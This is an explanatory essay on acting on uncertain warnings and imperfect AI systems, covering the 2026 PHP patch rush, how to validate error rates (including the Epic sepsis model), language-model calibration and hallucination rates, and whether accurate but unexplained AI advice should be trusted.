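Holding a container is a way to act on a warning without committing to it. Any dangerous goods stay off the road while inspectors check, and if they find nothing, the owner has lost a day rather than a shipment. A mistaken hold does less harm than a mistaken refusal, so much weaker evidence can justify it. The same reasoning applies whenever a decision can be split into a reversible step and an irreversible one. Officials could stop the boarding of the Chinese ship because the aircraft could still turn back. Following the ship at a distance while someone reread the intercepts would have kept the choice open longer and at less risk.

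A step that an organisation can reverse may still do permanent harm to the person affected. A bank can unfreeze an account in a moment, but by then a family may have missed the rent and lost its home. A hold is useful only if somebody uses the time to check. Without a named checker and an expiry date, it becomes a refusal that nobody decided on.

### The rush to patch in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, thousands of organisations faced this choice at the same time. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP in August, and that the Google-owned firm Wiz later found two with the help of several models. The flaws could let an attacker without a password run code on somebody else's server. PHP's maintainers prepared a patch to fix the flaws, but word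 got out on 20 October, a day before the patch was ready.

Some of the damage came from earlier delay. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that early signs of one of the flaws appeared in 2024. Work on it stalled because nobody had yet shown a practical attack, the possible repairs involved awkward trade-offs, and the volunteers who run the project could not agree. The PHP Foundation, which funds developers, calls this "a structural failure". Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, before public disclosure. A security researcher quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) said that after disclosure, attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes, and then into the millions. He knew of no confirmed breaches by 28 October, but said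 that these usually come to light weeks or months later.

Many organisations took systems offline, a step they could reverse. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, issued by Britain's cybersecurity agency, advised those that could not fix a system immediately to consider taking it offline until they could. The Dutch government shut down several sites, including DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services. Britain, Finland and France also suspended services, but a Dutch newspaper reported that many other countries seemed to have intervened less drastically, so the Dutch shutdown may have been excessive. The lack of known breaches does not show that it was, because the shutdowns may have prevented some. It would also help to know how much DigiD's users lost while it was down.

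Haste seems to have caused damage too. In mid-November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down during what the agency said was routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, after which some systems did "not come back up". Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, explains in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that engineers install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, in components that everything else depends on. Experts suspect that this contributed to other outages that month, including at banks and airlines, but they have not shown it. Waiting would not always have helped. Microsoft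 traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing months earlier.

Since nobody can patch everything at once, the order matters. Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. That is a minimum, but it suggests that treating every flaw as an emergency would mean taking the risks of haste many times over for little benefit. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had ordered civilian federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk instead of a general severity score, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, explains. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a report for the Taiwanese technology site iThome, lists the four criteria:

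- whether the affected system is open to the internet
- whether attackers have already used the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- whether it gives them full or only partial control

Depending on the answers, an agency must address a flaw within three days, 14 days or 60 days, or by the next upgrade. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that for the most dangerous flaws, the agency may fix the system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. The directive thus sorts flaws by how much harm a delay could do, and it allows a reversible step when an agency doesn't trust the patch. An agency can also install the patch on a few machines first and keep the old version ready.

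### Does a fast rival remove the choice?

Some people argue against waiting when an opponent will not wait. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument in a memorandum to commanders, one of three that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports his conclusion that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (AI not quite doing what its users intend). According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also counted obstacles in testing and evaluation among the department's "operational risks".

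The argument is right that a rival's speed makes delay more harmful. If the rival will strike in ten minutes and the check takes twenty, the check is useless, however doubtful the case. A ship's crew has no time for a second opinion when a missile is closing in. Software defenders are in a similar position. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that with AI, most attackers can build a working attack in under an hour.

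But Hegseth's memorandum is mainly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how fast they make each decision with it. An army can introduce a targeting system within weeks and still spend an hour checking a target. Rushing adoption may make those checks more necessary, since the system will have had less testing. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast AI is adopted, not how reliable it is. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* also questioned its assumption that a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage.

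Acting faster also helps only if the action is right. Boarding the Chinese ship an hour sooner would have gained the United States nothing and given China a grievance. If two rivals both stop checking because they fear each other's speed, each becomes more likely to attack in response to a false alarm, and the other would then have a real attack to respond to.

The deadline also depends partly on preparation. During the Cold War both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines that a first strike was unlikely to destroy, so that their leaders could wait out a doubtful warning and still be able to retaliate. Petrov's missing minutes therefore mattered less than they otherwise would have. In the PHP case, one researcher told Greig that organisations which knew where all their PHP was running faced "an afternoon of updates", while the others had to search for forgotten servers as the attacks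 began. Preparation costs money and cannot cover everything, and where a threat leaves no time even for a prepared check, waiting is not an option. Commanders who cite a rival's speed as a reason not to wait should therefore be able to say what the rival could do in the time a particular check would take. The rival could often do very little in that time if the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

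## How can anyone know how often the system is wrong?

The port's arithmetic depends on the software flagging 90% of dangerous containers and 5% of harmless ones. If it flagged only 60% of the dangerous ones, the port would release 20 of them a day instead of 5, and the daily cost of following the software would rise from 993 units to 2,478. A real port would probably get such figures from the software's seller and would need a way to check them.

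### What a test has to cover

A supplier's honest test of its software can still mislead the port. Suppose the supplier packs 1,000 containers, puts something dangerous in half of them, and finds that the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In that test, 95% of the flags are right. At the port, where only one container in 200 is dangerous, just 8.3% of the same software's flags would be right. The test also covers only the hiding places the supplier's staff thought of, and smugglers may think of others.

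The test cases should therefore come from the port's own traffic, and the supplier should not have used them to build the software. It also helps to have someone other than the supplier run the test, as banks do when they validate credit models.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the 50 dangerous containers are ordinary and 10 are refrigerated. Software that finds all 40 ordinary ones and 5 refrigerated ones has the advertised detection rate of 90%, but a smuggler who uses a refrigerated container has an even chance of getting through. The port needs separate figures for each kind of cargo, each kind of scanner, and any other condition that might affect the result.

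### No errors so far

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If software makes an error with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which error rate would make a clean run so lucky that it had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

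p ≈ 3 / n.

If software makes no errors in n trials, its tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. To support a claim of at most one error in 10,000, a supplier needs about 30,000 trials without an error. If the software makes a single error, the supplier needs about 47,000 trials in total.

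The trials also have to use dangerous containers. To show that the software misses no more than one in 10,000 of them, the port would need to test it on 30,000. Only 50 arrive each day, so this would take 600 days, even if inspectors opened every container to find them. If the 30,000 were nearly identical containers from one shipper, they would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the trials would not be independent.

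Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups, such as one sex or age group. If a supplier's system makes no errors in 30,000 trials, 300 of them on refrigerated containers, the results support an upper limit of one error in 10,000 overall, but only one in 100 for refrigerated containers. Treating this limit as an estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the port's inspectors only glance inside the door, they will find few errors even if the software makes many.

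### The sepsis model

A sepsis warning model used in American hospitals shows how far a developer's figures can differ from those of an outside test. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that regularly scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

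*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group that an alert could have helped most.

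Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the university, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Another weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

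*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model gave figures from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less seriously ill and sepsis is rarer. Hospitals with sicker patients and more sepsis have a greater need for help with it.

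In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which this time supported the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

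The details matter to any hospital that wants to rely on those figures:

- The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected.
- The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before then, and the researchers left them out. If the hospital counted them as misses, the detection rate would fall from 60% to 42%.
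- The share of correct alerts was much lower when the researchers counted every score above the cut-off instead of every patient. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model on 198,494 visits in and around Boston. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. More than two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. These easy cases raised the overall AUROC a lot, since it fell to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

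Outside testing led to a better model, but the change was slow and incomplete. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original. Neither of the 2026 tests could show whether the alerts saved lives.

### When conditions change

A hospital's patients can change after it has properly tested a model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the first Epic model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first case and 21% three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

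The researchers did not measure accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. But staff can count alerts on the same day, long before they know which ones were correct, and a sudden change is a good reason to test the model again. If a new way of packing defeated the port's software, staff might miss the drop in flags on a single day, but a week's average would show it clearly if traffic were otherwise steady.

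A system can become less accurate while raising the same number of alerts, so counting alerts cannot replace continuing to check its results against what was really there. AI weather forecasts are easy to check because people can observe the weather the next day, whatever anyone decides. In many other uses, people find out later than that whether the system was right, or never find out.

### When nobody learns the outcome

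Even if the port could open every flagged container, it would find the same 45 dangerous ones a day whether the software had missed 5 others or 500. Banks have a similar problem because they never find out whether the loan applicants they refused would have repaid.

If the port moved 30 of its daily inspections to randomly chosen unflagged containers, it would normally find a dangerous one about once every two months. If smugglers discovered a way of packing that the software never flagged, the port would find one about every six days. The random inspections would therefore give some warning of such a failure, but the port might need almost three weeks to be reasonably sure of finding even one dangerous container.

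Sampling unflagged containers would be a poor way to measure ordinary performance. If inspectors opened 900 of them in a month and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share that are dangerous at one in 300. At that rate, about 32 dangerous containers could still get through every day. The port would need at least a year of samples to distinguish 5 misses a day from 10 with much confidence.

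Inspectors could get an answer sooner by hiding dummy weapons in containers and sending them through with the normal traffic. A hundred dummies would give a useful estimate of the detection rate within days. But like the supplier's test, this one would cover only hiding methods that inspectors already knew about.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Suppose a sepsis alert correctly flags a patient's infection, and a doctor gives antibiotics before any organ fails. The patient never develops sepsis, so the hospital's records show a false alarm, and the model appears less accurate as doctors prevent more cases.

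Records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the four-system test, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the records showed organ trouble and doctors had taken a sample for culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and so help turn a doubtful case into a correct prediction. If the model missed a patient with sepsis and nobody treated them, the miss would not be counted. The researchers were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived, and staff were already used to alerts from the older alarm it replaced.

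The Boston researchers avoided the problem by running the model silently. It produced a score every 15 minutes, but doctors did not see the scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. This gives a cleaner result, but no patient benefits from a correct alert during the test. Hospitals that already depend on a model may be unwilling to switch it off, which is why the four health systems did not run both versions silently. The best time for a silent test is therefore before anyone relies on the system.

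### How sure is a language model?

A language model produces sentences rather than a number for every patient, as a sepsis model does, so someone has to estimate its confidence in them. Developers can look at the probabilities that the model gave to the words it chose, but these depend on wording as well as facts. For example, a model may have high confidence that a ship left Shanghai and still divide its probability between "left", "sailed from" and "departed". A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that number is also generated text and could be wrong. The user can also ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. This exposes made-up details that change between answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

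*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, lists other methods, such as comparing the outputs of several models. Whatever the method, users have to check the model's calibration before they can rely on its stated confidence, and check it again when the model changes. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that, on a set of exam questions, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before the final stage of training, but matched much less well afterwards.

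Forecasting contests offer more recent evidence, because they score probabilities against what happened. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas they had led by 20 points in spring 2025. The best systems can therefore give useful probabilities when they are built for forecasting, but an ordinary chatbot may not be well calibrated when an analyst asks it about a ship's cargo.

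Models also differ in how often they decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm counts the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining, and calls this the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

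A rate of 59% means that the model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it does not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 100 makes 59 mistakes. One that answers only 400 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the other 600 makes 66. The first model makes fewer mistakes because it answers more questions correctly. But on a question it cannot answer, it is over five times as likely to make something up, which matters because analysts often ask about obscure things.

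Error rates are also hard to state for written analysis, because a report contains many claims. If each of 40 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is only 13%. A single confidence figure for a report therefore has no clear meaning. It makes more sense to give confidence figures for the few claims the decision depends on.

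### What the person deciding needs to hear

Even a well-measured error rate is of little use if the decision-maker never sees it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study of this problem from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then gave 16 senior officials an exercise about election security, using results from an imaginary but plausible AI classifier.

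The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources that people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They thought its findings could justify an investigation but not, on their own, a high-stakes action. A few officials with more technical knowledge asked how the developers had trained and tested the system. These officials led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they did not "feel confident enough to make a decision".

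The officials knew that researchers were watching and that nothing real was at stake, so they may have been more careful than usual. They also knew the intelligence came from AI, which may not have been obvious to the commanders who read the report on the Chinese ship.

Hughes and colleagues recommend that every assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, with further details available on request. They also propose short expert briefings just before major decisions, training for analysts and officials, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems. The analyst who writes the assessment would still be responsible for judging the system's error rates. Most participants thought the final report usually needed to say only that AI had played a part.

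To keep the message simple, the researchers suggest reducing the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combining them into one rating of "statistical confidence". The single rating could leave out too much. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single flag is right, as at the port, and past consistency can also mislead, because the researchers cite a finding that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases. An analyst would need to know how the system performed on similar cases and how recently anyone had checked.

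CETaS has continued this work. It published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. In that report, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) concluded that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical crises. They recommended that analysts compare the outputs of several models and treat them as evidence, not as finished intelligence. AI forecasting has improved sharply since then, as the Metaculus results show. But however much models improve, there are few cases to test them on because, as the researchers also pointed out, such crises are rare. On accreditation, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, still found several factors limiting both the supply of and demand for services that check AI systems.

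### Likelihood and confidence

British intelligence analysts already have a standard way to describe uncertainty, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). They express how likely something is in words from the Probability Yardstick, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. They separately rate their confidence in the judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also include a short statement of what remains uncertain and, where possible, how to reduce the uncertainty.

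Words for probability are less clear than they seem. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets what probability each term suggested.

| Term | Range on the Yardstick | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
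| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 60% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | 95% |

The participants' estimates for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%, and the median reader thought it more likely than "highly unlikely". They were not native English speakers and could not see the numerical ranges as they answered. Readers in London might do better, although the researchers cite earlier evidence that printing the ranges helps little. The researchers also tried showing probability by the darkness or thickness of lines on a chart, but neither worked better than words.

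The British guidance uses words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. That reason is weaker for software with a measured error rate. The Yardstick would also be too coarse for the port, because "remote chance" covers both 0.5%, at which the port should release a container, and 4%, at which it should refuse it. The 8.3% for an average flagged container falls in the gap between two of the Yardstick's terms.

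It is harder to object to stating a confidence rating separate from the likelihood. Suppose an analyst had written that the Chinese ship was "likely" to be carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, meaning a probability of about 60%. That judgement might rest on three independent sources that analysts had examined closely, and they could learn nothing more before the ship docked. Or it might rest on a chatbot's summary of intercepts that no analyst had read. The likelihood would be 60% in both cases, but confidence would be high with the three sources and low with the summary.

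A commander who heard only the likelihood, and who would board the ship at any probability above 50%, would board in both cases. Waiting would gain nothing with the three sources, but with the summary, an analyst might be able to read the intercepts in an hour and end up at either 95% or 5%. If 60% is a fair estimate beforehand, there is about a 39% chance that the analyst ends up at 5% and the wait prevents a mistaken boarding.

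Combining the probability and the analyst's confidence in it into one figure would hide the difference between them. If the analyst lowered 60% to 40% because the evidence was thin, the commander might drop a case that deserved an hour's reading. A commander who saw only "low confidence" might think the ship was probably harmless.

Dreslin and Baweja found some support in earlier research for also explaining why a system is uncertain. In the studies they reviewed, people benefited most from this explanation, and they lost less trust after an error if the system had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. The PNNL researchers planned to interview analysts about how they use such information from AI, but had not done so when they published in July 2025. For the ship, the explanation could have been one sentence: "Low confidence, because no analyst has compared this summary with the intercepts."

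## Should an answer without a reason be trusted?

A port that has tested its software properly knows how often the flags are right, but it may still not know why the software flagged a particular container. Some people think a good enough record justifies relying on an answer nobody can explain, while others think important decisions also need reasons.

### The case for a track record

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to prescribe both, because patients got better.

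But convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers also had a theory about why large doses of beta-carotene should protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a major trial early because the people taking it had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. A doctor who insisted on a plausible mechanism might have rejected lithium and recommended beta-carotene.

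If test results can justify using a drug, they can justify using software too. As with a drug, the results apply only to the tested uses, and hospitals need to keep testing as conditions change. Within those limits, a hospital that turns down the more accurate system because it doesn't explain its answers will miss illnesses it could have found.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this argument a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, people have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff can trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because the program is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation. The evidence for reliability includes tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that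 a result is not an artefact of the model's assumptions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma stress that reliability can differ between institutions, as it did for Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

They also doubt that explanations can justify trust instead. Developers often explain an opaque program with a second program, which might produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered most. But the second program may leave out something important, and the user can't see how it works any better than the first, so they have only moved their trust from one opaque program to another.

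That objection does not apply to a model simple enough for people to read in full, such as a checklist that adds two points for an unknown shipper and three for a wrong weight. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Durán and Jongsma describe her position as excluding black boxes from sensitive areas such as medicine.

Rudin's case is strongest where the simple model is just as accurate, which she thinks is common when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as ages and test results. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models could defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to find patterns in more data than people can handle. An organisation can check whether an interpretable model is as accurate on its own data by building both kinds and comparing them. Suppose the port had an interpretable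 model that flagged the same 5% of harmless containers but caught only 80% of the dangerous ones, instead of 90%. It would miss five more dangerous containers a day, so choosing it for its reasons would cost the port 495 units a day.

An accurate system also does no good if people ignore its advice. Some authors have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, but doctors accept only half its advice, chosen more or less at random, and otherwise rely on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. They will be right 80% of the time, compared with 85% if they always accept the advice of an interpretable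 system that is right 85% of the time. This reply depends on how doctors behave, though, and they might come to accept the black box after seeing its results.

### What people need reasons for

Critics of the track-record argument think people need reasons to notice an unfamiliar case, correct a mistake or contest a decision.

The software's record covers only past cases. If an inspector knows that the software relies heavily on a container's weight, she can predict that it will miss a smuggler who matches the declared weight. Otherwise she can learn this only from the software's misses, which the port rarely discovers. Engineers can reduce this problem without explaining the software by making it warn inspectors when a container looks unlike any in the test. But the warning works only if the container differs in a way the engineers thought to measure.

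Seeing the reasons for a model's answers can reveal a mistake even when the model has a good record. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

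In this case the critics seem to have the better argument. A defender of track records can reply that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. A trial of the actual decision would have exposed the difference. However, an ordinary test on past records would have found nothing wrong, and a trial might have harmed patients to discover something that a doctor could notice by reading the model.

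Another reply is that people's reasoning is opaque too. A doctor's judgement depends partly on associations she could not put into words, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalisations. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and remain responsible for the results. So it would be unfair to require only software to give a complete account of every calculation. But colleagues can ask a doctor whether she noticed the patient's asthma and check her answer against the notes.

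The need for reasons is clearest when somebody wants to contest a decision. A loan applicant who is told that the bank recorded her income as £2,000 instead of £20,000 can send a payslip. She can't identify the mistake if the bank tells her only that its software is right 95% of the time. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources, however accurate the AI is. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation.

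People rarely need to know everything that happened inside the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors think can no longer help. A major cause of disputes with families is a lack of openness about what doctors expect and whether they are stopping because treatment is futile or because resources are short. The paper considers whether more accurate predictions might make up for an opaque system. Accuracy could help with what doctors expect, but families would still need the hospital to tell them whether it needs the bed, which it can do without explaining the software.

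Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. They imagine software that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. They may agree on the probability of sepsis and disagree only about how bad it would be to treat needlessly or wait too long, so they act at different probabilities. Parents can reasonably ask a doctor to explain that choice, even if nobody can explain how the software reached the probability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

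### Forecasts that the weather tests

AI weather forecasting is close to an ideal case for the track-record argument. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running an AI model operationally alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF said the AI model did better on many measures, by up to 20%. The physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture move, while the AI model learned from past weather, and a forecaster can't tell from its internal numbers why it predicted rain for tomorrow. But she can see the next day whether it rained, so it would be hard to justify ignoring the better forecast of a storm's path just because nobody could explain it.

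ECMWF is working on removing a forecasting step that people can inspect. Forecasters normally estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining a recent forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft, then calculate how the atmosphere will change. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system that goes directly from the observations to the forecast. If the forecast is bad, a meteorologist has no starting estimate to check for errors, but she can still score the forecast the same way as a conventional one.

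The track record must come from the conditions in which people will use the system. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) presents an AI model of river flow trained on real weather forecasts as well as historical data. In use, such a model relies on rainfall forecasts, which are sometimes wrong, so a test that used only measured rain would make its flood warnings look better than they are.

Records also build up more slowly as forecasts look further ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year gives 365 results for next-day forecasts but contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods. Researchers can get more cases by testing a model on earlier years that it was not trained on. They can also compare its forecasts with those from weather centres around the world, using a shared archive that has run for two decades (ECMWF, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026).

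A one-off strategic judgement has almost none of these advantages. Suppose the US government asks an AI model whether China will retaliate if American forces board a Chinese ship. There have not been hundreds of similar boardings to test the model on. If the government calls off the boarding, it will never find out whether the forecast was right. If it goes ahead, officials may still disagree about whether a trade restriction three months later counts as retaliation. Unlike a storm, China might also guess what the Americans expect and do something else.

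The government could look at how well the model forecasts in general. The Metaculus results suggest that some AI systems are about as good as professional forecasters across many questions, which is a reason to take their answers seriously. But a good average over elections, prices and scientific results may hide poor performance on naval crises, just as the port software's average could hide its weakness with refrigerated containers.

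Reasons cannot replace the missing record, because a plausible story about Chinese motives may be as untested as the forecast. But they can break the judgement into smaller claims, some of which officials can check, such as who owns the ship and how China responded to earlier boardings.

### When explanations help

Many explanations that come with AI advice are not so easy to check. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments suggest that these benefits depend a great deal on the explanation.

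In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations and made one in three wrong. Five experienced specialists had rated the drugs for each patient, and based on those ratings clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

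Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others had an empty one, which said only that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes. A third group listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, and a fourth gave relevant rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With advice, they scored:

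| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

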